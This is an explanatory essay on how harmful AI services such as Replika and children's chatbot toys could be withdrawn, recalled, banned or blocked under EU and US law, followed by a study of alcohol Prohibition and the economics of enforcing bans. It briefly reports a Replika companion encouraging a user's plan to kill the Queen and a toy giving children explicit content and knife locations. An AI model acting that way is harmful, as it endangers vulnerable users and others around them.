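# Can a popular but harmful AI service be withdrawn?

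## What does withdrawing an AI service mean, and who can order it?

Replika is a companion chatbot, an AI program that plays the part of a friend or partner in open-ended conversation. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 student users, thirty of whom volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. In 2023 a London court sentenced another user, Jaswant Singh Chail, who had entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow after his Replika encouraged his plan to kill the Queen.

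A *withdrawal* is any measure that ends the supply of a service or model to people who could use it before. It can be quite limited. Suppose that a government, or Luka, the company behind Replika, decided to withdraw Replika because it did more harm than good. If Apple and Google dropped the app from their stores, nobody new could install it, but people who already had it could keep talking to their companions. A *recall* is a withdrawal that also reaches the copies users already have, which are returned, disabled or deleted.

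A *ban* is a legal rule that forbids supplying or using a service, or a whole kind of service. A ban does not switch a service off by itself, so if Luka ignored one, Replika would keep running until somebody enforced it. A *block* is a technical measure that stops people in one country from reaching a service that still runs elsewhere. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026. If a country blocked Replika, Replika would still have all its users' conversations, and anyone who got around the block could still use it.

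Governments often want a narrower measure, a *partial ban*, which covers only some users, features or purposes, such as companion chatbots for minors or romantic role-play. In principle, a partial ban on Replika would exclude fourteen-year-olds but not the adults who depend on the service. In practice, enforcing an age limit usually means checking adults' ages too. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* describes a New York measure that left the state attorney general to write the rules for determining users' ages. A partial ban can also block more than its sponsors intended. The state's Business Council objected that the bill defined chatbots so broadly that it would in effect shut minors out of ordinary online tools.

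How far a recall can go depends mostly on where the model runs. Replika is a *hosted service*, meaning that the AI runs on computers the provider controls and the phone app sends and receives messages. When the provider turns those computers off, every installed app stops working, and no user has to return or delete anything. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight model* (the numbers that a neural network adjusts during training and that determine its answers), copy them, and run the model without the developer. The developer can remove the file from its website and change the licence, but neither step affects copies people have already downloaded. Many products combine the two approaches. For example, a companion app may run another company's open-weight model on its own servers. Closing the app ends that companion but leaves the model available to other apps.

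The US government has already tried to withdraw a financial service that had no central operator to shut it down. Packin and Jabotinsky's *Blacklisting or Banning Technologies That Scare Us* discusses Tornado Cash, a program on a public network that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments. The US Treasury blacklisted it in August 2022 for allegedly helping to launder more than $7 billion, which made it illegal for Americans to use. It still reportedly processed over $2 million in transactions the next day. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning the parts of the code that no one could change, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

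### The chatbot toys of 2026

Even for hosted services, a seller can stop selling without recalling anything. Children's chatbot toys are talking robots or plush animals that connect over the internet to an AI model. In November 2026 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of seven of them. *Your Kid's AI Friend Was Delisted, Not Recalled* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one of them, a panda made by GoLabs, produced sexually explicit information, explained how to light a match and listed ten places in the house to look for knives.

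On 23 November more than 150 child-safety groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay about AI toys. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian reporting, *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), they asked the retailers to stop selling the toys until the toys were shown to be safe, and to offer refunds to customers who had already bought one. They counted about 50 such toys on Amazon's US site and nearly 30 on its UK site.

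Amazon largely met the first request. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that the company removed toys from eight brands, by the advocacy group Fairplay's count, and told PIRG that brands now need approval to sell AI toys in its store. AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale. Amazon also said it would not sell the toys in California once that state's ban begins, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. Walmart told Giella it already blocks connected toys that fail its certification requirements. eBay had not followed Amazon when Giella wrote on 3 December, but Brinsa, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that eBay has since announced a worldwide ban.

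The removals were not fully effective at first. Bot Mutiny reports that one plush bunny, connected to ChatGPT and listed for ages three and up, came back on Amazon after 48 hours under a different seller, and Amazon had to take it down again. The removals also made little distinction between safer and riskier products. Miko, one of the eight brands, points out that PIRG's report credited it with the most consistent safety guardrails, and PIRG's testers had found that parents could turn off the Miko 3's chatbot entirely.

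The retailers did not go as far as offering refunds, and Brinsa notes that neither Amazon nor eBay has said what will happen to the toys already in people's homes. A panda that a family bought in October therefore still works in December, as long as the computers behind it keep running. The retailers could write to past buyers and pay for returns, but they cannot turn off the toys' AI. The toymaker can, and so can the company that supplies the AI. ChatGPT's terms require users to be at least 13, so OpenAI would have grounds to cut off a toymaker that connected a toddler's bunny to it. Every bunny of that make would then stop talking, wherever a family had bought it, which would amount to a full recall without anyone having to return a toy.

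Like the retailers, the new state laws appear to stop sales without disabling toys that families already own. In September, California's governor signed a four-year moratorium on making and selling certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16, effective 1 January 2027. New York's five-year moratorium followed on 24 November; it covers toys for children of 12 and younger and takes effect on 22 February 2027. In Giella's description, both laws govern manufacture and sale, and New York's also governs distribution, but neither is said to require disabling toys already sold. Still, a legislature has a large advantage over the authorities described below, because it can forbid a whole category in advance without first proving a violation against each company.

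### Powers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is the most explicit law on the subject, although it uses terms more narrowly than ordinary speech does. Article 3 of the text adopted in 2024 defines withdrawing an AI system as preventing one that is still "in the supply chain" from being made available on the market. Recalling a system means getting it back to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it once deployers have it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Read literally, the definition of a recall therefore does not cover a system that only private individuals have, such as a companion app on someone's phone. This matters little for a hosted service, because ending supply also ends use, but it could matter more for a toy or a program that people run at home.

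Article 79 gives the main power over AI systems to national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product safety. (Where one company builds both the system and the general-purpose model under it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office can exercise the same powers.) If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system against the Act. If it finds a breach, it can require the operator to correct the fault, withdraw the system or recall it within at most fifteen working days. If the operator does too little, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system in its own country, and other member states and the Commission can then object.

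So risk alone is generally not enough; the authority also has to find that the system breaks a rule. For the Act's "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 82 also allows action against a system that complies but is still dangerous. A general companion chatbot does not normally fall in that category. To have Replika withdrawn, an authority would probably have to show something like a breach of Article 5, which prohibits manipulative techniques and the exploitation of people's age or disability where these cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. That would be hard to prove about a product whose users say they chose it and like it.

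Under Article 93, the Commission may ask providers of general-purpose models, the large models on which many different services run, to comply with their duties, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It may ask for risk reduction only if it has a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level. For a withdrawal, the article requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, which gives the Commission considerable discretion, subject to review by the courts. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models, so it is unclear what a provider would have to do about an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models date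 only from August 2026, and no popular chatbot appears so far to have been removed from the market under Article 79 or Article 93.

ChatGPT now falls under a second European law, the Digital Services Act. In August 2026 the EU made it the first AI chatbot on the Act's list of very large digital services, which face stricter safety duties, according to CNA's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The Act works mainly through risk assessments and fines. As a last resort, a court can order a temporary restriction of access, but only if the infringement persists, causes serious harm and amounts to a criminal offence that threatens people's life or safety. The restriction lasts four weeks, though the court can allow extensions.

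Data-protection law has had more practical effect than either. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a national authority can order a company to stop processing people's personal data, temporarily or permanently, and a chatbot cannot operate without processing what its users type. The authority has to show a breach of data-protection rules, such as the lack of a lawful basis for using the data, but not that the service does more harm than good. Italy's authority used this power against Replika in February 2023, citing the risks to minors and emotionally fragile people and the lack of any real age check, and against ChatGPT a few weeks later. These orders reached popular services quickly, but because the legal fault lay in how data was handled, a company could hope to fix it by changing its notices, age checks and legal basis while leaving the chatbot largely unchanged.

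The same law may extend to the model. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded that an authority could in some cases order a developer to erase a model it had built on unlawfully processed data.

### Powers in the United States

American regulators used that remedy several years earlier. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has required companies to delete models along with the data used to build them.

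Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photographs, misled many users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures, and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the face-recognition models it had developed from users' photos and videos. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight and collected their data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. In 2022 it agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The system repeatedly flagged innocent customers, and staff then followed, searched or accused them. A 2023 settlement barred Rite Aid from using such systems for five years and required it to delete the images and the algorithms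 built on them.

All three cases were settlements, so no court decided whether the FTC could have forced deletion on a company that fought back. None of them took a popular service away from its users either. Everalbum had already closed Ever in 2020, and Rite Aid's shoppers had never asked for facial recognition. An order to delete a model also covers only the copies that the company controls or can tell its partners to destroy.

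The legal test helps explain the pattern. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The company behind a popular chatbot can cite its satisfied users as evidence of those benefits. To prove deception, the FTC only has to show a misleading claim or omission that would matter to a reasonable customer, without weighing harm against benefits. This makes it easier to bring a case over how a company obtained its data than over whether its product is good for people.

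Congress is considering more direct powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

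Most of this concerns models that the public does not have yet. Refusing a release is politically much easier than withdrawing a service, because nobody has come to rely on an unreleased model. The executive branch already does something similar. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes an unpublished administration framework that works as a de facto licensing system, with outsiders unsure which models it covers.

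Some of the proposals would apply to models already in use. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders. This power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the Act's other measures would wait 18 months. According to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Act reserves this power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A separate bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown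 in certain emergencies.

Whether these texts would apply to a service like Replika depends mainly on how they define danger. The July version of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which she has since revised, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone to develop a biological weapon. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill with nearly the same thresholds. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that, under this bill, a judge in Washington could halt the release or use of a model only if harm on that scale were imminent.

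A companion chatbot harms people one at a time, in separate conversations, over months. Fifty suicides among its users might never count as a single incident, and a lawyer would struggle to call any one of them an imminent catastrophe. The July bill also applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), so a companion built on a smaller model would fall outside it however many people it hurt. The phrase "serious and immediate danger" is looser and might cover more cases, depending on the final text. On the whole, Congress is drafting these powers for weapons and runaway systems, while the states have legislated about chatbots that are bad for the people who enjoy them.

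Private parties can also ask a court to intervene. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal (November 2026) reported in "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development". The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which would leave today's chatbots running. California's unfair competition statute requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the practice, which may be hard to show for models not yet built.

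## Did alcohol Prohibition reduce drinking, and why was it repealed?

Prohibition, the United States' national ban on alcohol from January 1920 to December 1933, is the best-known attempt to take a popular but harmful product off the market. Historians and economists still disagree about whether it worked, partly because nobody recorded how much Americans drank in those years.

The ban responded to a health problem. Consumption of pure alcohol per person rose by nearly a third between 1900 and 1913, according to the historian Jack Blocker's 2006 essay *Did Prohibition Really Work?* It reached 2.6 US gallons (9.8 litres) a year for each person of drinking age, the highest level since the Civil War. Cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that heavy drinking often causes, killed about 15 in every 100,000 Americans a year.

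### What the ban covered

The states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment to the Constitution in January 1919. It prohibited making, selling, transporting, importing or exporting "intoxicating liquors" for drinking, but did not define "intoxicating". Nine months later, Congress set the threshold at 0.5% alcohol by volume in the *National Prohibition Act* (1919), usually called the Volstead Act, so the ban covered ordinary beer and wine as well as spirits.

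Drinking stayed legal. The Act banned possession, but Blocker notes that it exempted alcohol people kept at home for themselves, their families and their guests. They could finish what they had bought before the ban and ferment fruit juice into cider or wine, according to Encyclopedia.com's *National Prohibition Act (1919)*. A doctor could prescribe a patient up to a pint of spirits every ten days, and priests and rabbis could obtain wine for religious services. The police could not get a warrant to search a private home unless someone was selling alcohol there or using part of the home for business. Prohibition therefore closed the suppliers but let customers keep the alcohol they already had.

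Prohibition closed most of the legal alcohol industry. In 1916 the United States had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer, and ten years later it had none. The number of legal retailers fell by 90%. It is harder to determine how much illegal and home-made alcohol replaced the legal supply.

### How much did people drink?

Economists can use tax records to estimate how much people drank before and after Prohibition. For the Prohibition years, they need proxies that rise and fall with drinking and that officials kept counting, usually deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. They can measure how closely a proxy followed drinking in the years with tax records, then use it to estimate drinking during Prohibition.

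Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated alcohol consumption from mortality, mental-health and crime statistics. They found that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose over several years to 60–70%. Just after repeal, it was almost the same as in the last years of Prohibition.

All of these proxies can mislead. Arrests depend on policing and on the strength of the drink. Irving Fisher, the leading academic supporter of Prohibition, argued that a tenth as much bootleg liquor would get a person equally drunk, so arrests could go up while drinking went down. Contaminated liquor could likewise raise deaths from alcoholism even as people drank less. Cirrhosis usually follows years of heavy drinking, but the liver can partly recover when a drinker stops, so cirrhosis deaths might fall soon after people cut back and rise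 only slowly after they resume.

Jeffrey Miron later concluded, in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999), that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. His analysis allowed for other influences on drinking and on the proxies used to measure it.

How much Prohibition reduced drinking depends largely on when the fall in drinking began. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, calculated that cirrhosis killed an average of 7.3 people per 100,000 a year during Prohibition, against 11.5 in the other years between 1900 and 1997. But the death rate had been falling slowly since 1908 and quickly since about 1916, and by 1919, the year before national Prohibition, it had almost reached its 1920 level. Earlier writers had credited the ban with cutting cirrhosis by almost half after comparing years such as 1915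 and 1925, so their estimate included a decline that came before national Prohibition.

Dills and Miron doubt that the states' own prohibition laws explain this early fall. More than thirty states had passed one by 1920, but the steepest declines came in states that had not, including New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Many of the state laws were also weak. Alabama, for example, let each citizen import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days. Federal wartime measures are a more plausible explanation, because Congress stopped distillers from using foodstuffs in 1917 and closed the breweries in 1918. However, Congress provided no money for enforcement, and people could still drink existing stocks. The war and the 1918 influenza epidemic may also have killed people who would otherwise have died of cirrhosis.

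To isolate the effect of national Prohibition, Dills and Miron estimated an equation for the cirrhosis death rate in each state:

cᵢₜ = αᵢ + γpᵢₜ + δzₜ + θPₜ + ρcᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + βxₜ + εᵢₜ

Here c is the death rate in state i in year t, and α is a constant for each state. The variable p marks a state's own prohibition law, and z marks the years 1917 to 1919. P marks national Prohibition (or, in some versions, spending on its enforcement), and θ is the effect of Prohibition. The variable x covers national influences such as income, alcohol taxes and the age of the population, as well as the cirrhosis rate in Britain, which had a temperance movement but no national ban. The term ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

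The equation also includes the previous year's death rate, because cirrhosis changes slowly. For the period 1900 to 1997, ρ came out at about 0.89, which means that 89% of any rise or fall carried over into the following year. More than half of a drop in 1919 would still have remained in 1924, with or without a ban. A low death rate in the mid-1920s is therefore weak evidence that Prohibition was working. (For 1900 to 1950, ρ was nearer 0.73, so the carry-over faded faster.)

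Dills and Miron then used the equation to estimate how much cirrhosis there would have been during the Prohibition years without the ban. Across twenty versions of the calculation, the estimated effect of Prohibition ranged from a 31% reduction in cirrhosis to a 21% increase, with an average reduction of 12.6%. They concluded that the ban reduced cirrhosis by about 10–20%.

### Why the estimates differ

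These results conflict less than they seem to, because Miron and Zwiebel estimated how much people drank, whatever the reason, while Dills and Miron estimated how much the ban changed one consequence of drinking. Americans could have been drinking a third less in the late 1920s than before the war even if Prohibition caused only part of the decline.

Cirrhosis deaths also fall less than drinking does. Dills and Miron estimate that a 10% fall in American alcohol consumption goes with a 4–7% fall in cirrhosis deaths, so a 10–20% fall in cirrhosis would correspond to very roughly a 15–45% fall in drinking. That would fit Miron and Zwiebel's figure for the later years. Cirrhosis also mostly reflects heavy drinking, and some studies find that heavy drinkers hardly respond to price. Moderate drinkers may have cut back more without much effect on cirrhosis deaths.

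Economists disagree about prices too. A common estimate is that alcohol prices rose by about 500%. Dills and Miron point out that such a rise should have almost eliminated cirrhosis if drinkers had responded as many studies of alcohol demand predict. They suspect the increase was much smaller, since the general price level had also risen by about 75% and some drinks cost less than before the war. Smuggling, home production, diverted industrial alcohol and medical prescriptions kept alcohol available. The ban may also have made drinking more attractive to some people, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

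Overall, Prohibition probably reduced drinking, and by more in its first years than in its last. The size of the reduction is quite uncertain.

### Did it do more good than harm?

In the Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* (1991), the economist Mark Thornton argues that Prohibition left the United States worse off. He accepts that people bought less alcohol, perhaps 20% less by the late 1920s, but argues that what they drank became more dangerous. A smuggler's largest cost is avoiding detection, and whisky is easier to hide than the same amount of alcohol in beer. Beer prices therefore rose by more than 700%, against 270% for spirits, and many drinkers switched to spirits. Most estimates put the drinks of the period at least 50% stronger than legal ones.

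Some of these drinks were poisonous because bootleggers used industrial alcohol, and the government required manufacturers to add toxic substances to it. Deaths from poisoned liquor rose from 1,064 in 1920 to 4,154 in 1925. Thornton also blames Prohibition for corruption, which was so common in the federal Bureau of Prohibition that the government had to reorganise it, and for crowded prisons. The number of federal convicts grew from about 4,000 before 1914 to 26,589 in 1932, largely because of alcohol offences.

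Thornton's evidence on murder is weaker. The national homicide rate rose from about 6 per 100,000 before Prohibition to nearly 10 in 1933, and fell after repeal. But his figures also show that the rate in large cities had already risen from 5.6 in the first decade of the century to 8.4 in the second, which he attributes partly to earlier drug and alcohol laws. There was gang violence over alcohol, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the national increase it caused.

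Blocker thinks that Prohibition was partly successful as a public health measure. Just after repeal, Americans drank 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol a year, less than half the pre-war peak, and in 1939, 42% told pollsters that they did not drink. Blocker acknowledges that the Depression left people with less money for alcohol. The 1950s are better evidence of a lasting change, because Americans were prosperous then and still drank only about 2 gallons a year. Consumption did not pass the old peak until the early 1970s. Miron and Zwiebel, however, estimate that drinking returned to near its pre-Prohibition level within about a decade of repeal. They may be using a lower starting point, but the disagreement makes a lasting change in habits less certain than a fall in drinking during the 1920s.

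Wayne Hall, a public health researcher, also rejects the idea that Prohibition proves alcohol bans always fail. In *What are the policy lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* (2010), he argues that later experience shows partial prohibitions can bring substantial health benefits without unacceptable social harm, even with little enforcement. Someone could accept this and still agree with Thornton that banning nearly all alcohol for everyone was a mistake.

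Repeal provides some of the best evidence about the ban's effects on health, because alcohol did not become legal everywhere at once. States could stay dry, and many let their counties or towns choose. By 1935, 2,120 counties allowed alcohol in some form and 991 did not. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2017) compares how infant deaths changed in these counties during the 1930s. The method accounts for lasting differences between counties, such as a stronger local taste for alcohol.

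Jacks and colleagues found that infant mortality rose by 4.0% in counties that legalised alcohol and by 4.7% in neighbouring dry counties, presumably because people crossed the county line to buy it. Together, these increases would mean 26,960 infant deaths attributable to repeal, but the exact number is uncertain, and the study's first draft put it at 13,665. The researchers suspect that more women drank during pregnancy, at a time when few people knew the risks, but they had no records of what mothers drank. Fathers' drinking, violence at home or money spent on alcohol may also have contributed.

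Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka also found support for Thornton's point about poisoning. Their paper *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (2020) estimates that when a city legalised alcohol, its death rate from accidents other than car crashes, including accidental poisoning, fell by 11.6%. But they judge that the increase in infant deaths was larger, and that repeal probably harmed public health at the time. The harm may also have lasted. *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (2023), by Jacks, Pendakur and colleagues, found that people born in wet states in the 1930s had 3.3% higher death rates between 1990 and 2004 than those born in dry states.

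These studies do not measure the murders, the prison sentences or the pleasure people took in drinking, so they cannot show whether Prohibition did more good than harm. But they make it hard to defend Thornton's claim that it brought no health benefits at all.

### Why voters ended it

The Volstead Act's strict definition of "intoxicating" caused resentment from the beginning. Congress wrote the act after the states had ratified the amendment, so nobody who voted for the amendment knew exactly what it would ban. Brewers had expected beer of moderate strength to stay legal. Many voters were used to state laws that closed saloons but let people order liquor for their homes. Some had supported Prohibition to control other people's drinking and were surprised that it also applied to their own.

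Organised opponents used this discontent. Conservative businessmen funded the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, which objected mainly to the growth of federal power. Hundreds of thousands of women joined the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform, which argued that the ban encouraged lawlessness. In the 1928 presidential election, though, Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition, easily defeated Al Smith, who opposed it. Hoover also benefited from an economic boom and from prejudice against Smith's Catholicism, so the result is only rough evidence of support for the ban.

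Weak enforcement may even have helped keep Prohibition popular because, as Blocker points out, it allowed people to vote against alcohol and still get a drink. In 1927 only 18 of the 48 states budgeted any money for enforcement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prohibition’s real lessons for drug policy* (2011).

The Great Depression made repeal more politically attractive. Jacks and colleagues note that alcohol had supplied about 15% of government revenue before 1920. Federal revenue from spirits fell from $365 million in 1919 to less than $13 million in 1929. By 1932 governments badly needed money to help the unemployed, and repeal offered tax revenue and jobs. Prohibition's supporters had also promised for years that it would make the country prosperous, so the economic collapse weakened their case.

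Franklin Roosevelt campaigned for repeal and won the presidency in November 1932. In March 1933 he signed a law allowing weak beer, and in December specially elected state conventions completed the ratification of the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended national Prohibition by repealing the Eighteenth. The Eighteenth is still the only constitutional amendment that Americans have repealed.

Others give more weight to personal freedom in explaining repeal. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, a history of the federal alcohol research agency, argues that Prohibition reduced alcohol problems but that Americans found the loss of autonomy excessive. This helps explain why so many people were ready to vote for repeal, but it explains the timing less well, since people had already lost the same freedom in 1928, when Hoover won. Even in the late 1930s, two fifths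 of Americans surveyed wanted national Prohibition back.

### What carries over to other products

A ban can substantially reduce the use of a product and still lose public support, partly because its benefits may be much harder to see than its harms. In 1933 everyone could see the closed breweries, the gangsters and the missing tax revenue, but no parents could know that their baby had survived because of Prohibition. Economists estimated the number of such babies more than eighty years later. A ban on a harmful chatbot would have a similar problem, because most of the people it protected would not know that it had protected them.

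Prohibition is a poorer guide to how well bans on other things would work. Alcohol is unusually easy to make, and few products supply so much of a government's revenue. It also has a very long history of accepted use, which the Los Angeles Times piece treats as the key difference between alcohol and illegal drugs. Blocker quotes the historian Ian Tyrrell's advice to study each drug separately, including how people produce it, what it is worth to smugglers, how easily they can hide it and what harm it does.

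By those standards, a hosted chatbot has little in common with alcohol. Its users have no stock of it and cannot make a replacement at home, as drinkers could make wine from grape juice. A downloaded open-weight model is more like a cellar of wine bought in 1919, except that using the model does not deplete it.

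## What does it cost to enforce a ban on something people want?

If enough people still want a banned product, someone will usually try to supply it, so the government has to keep spending money to make supply difficult. In *The Market for Illegal Goods*, Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) worked out when this spending is worthwhile. Their main example is illegal drugs, but the analysis applies to any good or service that a government tries to suppress by punishing suppliers. Whether the spending is worthwhile depends largely on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by one percent.

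### How enforcement affects a market

Imagine a market with many competing sellers, each of whom can supply another unit at the same cost, c. Competition pushes the price down to c. Then the police start arresting sellers and seizing goods. Sellers have to pay for hiding places, bribes and lost stock, so c rises, and the price rises with it. The ban may also cost buyers something other than money, such as the trouble of finding a seller or the risk of punishment. Becker and colleagues call this cost T, so what a buyer really pays is

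full price = c + T

Suppose that the police leave buyers alone, so that T is zero. Call the elasticity e. It is negative, because people buy less when the price goes up. If enforcement raises c by a small percentage, then, in percentages,

change in quantity = e × change in cost

change in total spending = (1 + e) × change in cost

The second line follows from the first because spending is price times quantity, and when two numbers change by small percentages, their product changes by about the sum of those percentages.

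Total spending matters because it shows how many resources the illegal trade uses up. Competing sellers make no profit on average, so the money buyers spend goes into producing, moving and hiding the goods, or covers sellers' losses when they are caught.

Estimates of e for illegal drugs vary a lot but centre on about −0.5. If enforcement raises sellers' costs by 20%, drug use falls by 10% and spending on drugs rises by 10%. (The formulas are approximations. Multiplying 1.2 by 0.9 gives a rise of 8%.) The police have then reduced drug use, but the drug trade uses more people, boats and guns than before. With an elasticity of −1.5, the same increase in costs would reduce use by 30% and spending by 10%.

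Economists call demand *inelastic* when e is between 0 and −1, as it seems to be for drugs. When demand is inelastic, tougher enforcement draws more resources into the illegal business.

Becker and colleagues also break down the illegal price:

price = (c + A)(1 + v) + vF

Here c is only the ordinary cost of production, A is what the seller spends on avoiding the police, v is the odds of getting caught, and F is the penalty. Say a smuggler pays $10 for a crate of whisky and $5 to hide it. The police catch one crate in five, seize it and fine the smuggler $20. They seize one crate for every four that arrive, so v is one quarter and smugglers must charge $23.75 a crate to break even on average. A smuggler who never gets caught makes $8.75 on each crate. If the government doubles the fine and nobody changes how they smuggle, the price rises to $28.75 and the uncaught smuggler's profit rises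 to $13.75. That money can pay for bribes, which helps explain why harsher penalties can go along with more corruption.

### When enforcement is worth it

Suppose now that the police work for free. Even then, reducing consumption pays only under a fairly strict condition.

When somebody consumes one unit less, society loses that unit's *marginal social value*. The buyer values the unit at about its price, P, since anyone who valued it less would not buy it. If the unit also does harm worth H, its marginal social value is P − H.

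The second is what happens to the resources that the trade uses. Selling one unit less removes P from total spending. But to get people to buy less, enforcement has to raise the price of all the units they still buy. The net saving is P(1 + 1/e), which can be negative. Reducing consumption therefore pays only if

marginal social value < P(1 + 1/e)

With an elasticity of −1.5, the right-hand side is one third of the price. With an elasticity of −0.5, it is minus the price, so enforcement is justified only if the last unit makes society worse off by more than its price.

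Suppose a companion app charges $20 a month and a ban would work as the drug war does, by raising illegal suppliers' costs. If the price elasticity of demand, e, is −0.5, enforcing the ban would be worthwhile only if the last month of use did more than $40 of harm. A month that does $30 of harm is a net loss to society of $10, but preventing it would use up another $20 of resources, so the government should not try to prevent it. If e is −1.5, the threshold falls to about $13 of harm.

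Policing costs money, and inelastic demand adds to the cost because a crackdown leaves nearly as many sellers to catch as before. But theory suggests that people respond more to the price of an addictive product in the long run than in the short run, so enforcement could look better after several years than after one.

### Why a tax can do better

A tax also raises the price and reduces consumption, but the extra money goes to the government, which can spend it on something useful, whereas sellers under a ban spend it on avoiding detection. The resources used in production fall as consumption falls, whatever the elasticity. If a dollar of tax revenue is worth a dollar to society, the best tax equals the harm, or $30 a month for the app that does $30 of harm.

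Becker and colleagues argue that a high tax won't drive sellers underground if the government makes underground selling less profitable than legal selling. If a ban would push the illegal price to $50, the government can keep the same penalties for untaxed sales and set a tax that brings the legal price to $49. Smugglers then lose their customers to legal shops, and the police have hardly anyone left to catch. On this argument, a tax can reduce consumption by as much as a ban, or more, at a lower cost.

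The argument depends on people wanting the product about equally whether or not it is legal. If many people avoid drugs because they are illegal, legalising and taxing them could increase use, and Becker and colleagues say the evidence on this is unclear. Violations of a ban can also be easier to prove in court than tax evasion. The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer have pointed out that finding a banned product is usually evidence of a crime, while a prosecutor in a tax case has to show that nobody paid the tax.

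How useful a tax would be depends on the AI service. An hourly tax on conversations with a companion chatbot would fall mostly on its heaviest users, which might be what the government wants, but a lonely widower helped by the app would pay the same rate as a teenager harmed by it. A tax makes little sense for a "nudify" tool, which uses AI to turn an ordinary photograph of somebody into a fake nude, because if nearly every use does more harm than good, the best amount of legal use is zero.

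Another option is to persuade people not to use the product. Becker and colleagues show that the case for doing this does not depend on how strongly demand responds to price, so public warnings could be worthwhile even where enforcement is not.

### What Prohibition cost to enforce

Congress gave the agency that enforced Prohibition $3.1 million in 1920 and almost $15 million in 1930, according to the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931), usually called the Wickersham report. About a tenth of the money went to narcotics work. The Coast Guard spent more than $13 million a year on top of this, according to Thornton's essay for the Cato Institute. Both sums are small next to the roughly $350 million a year in spirits tax that the federal government gave up, which supports the economic case for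 taxing alcohol.

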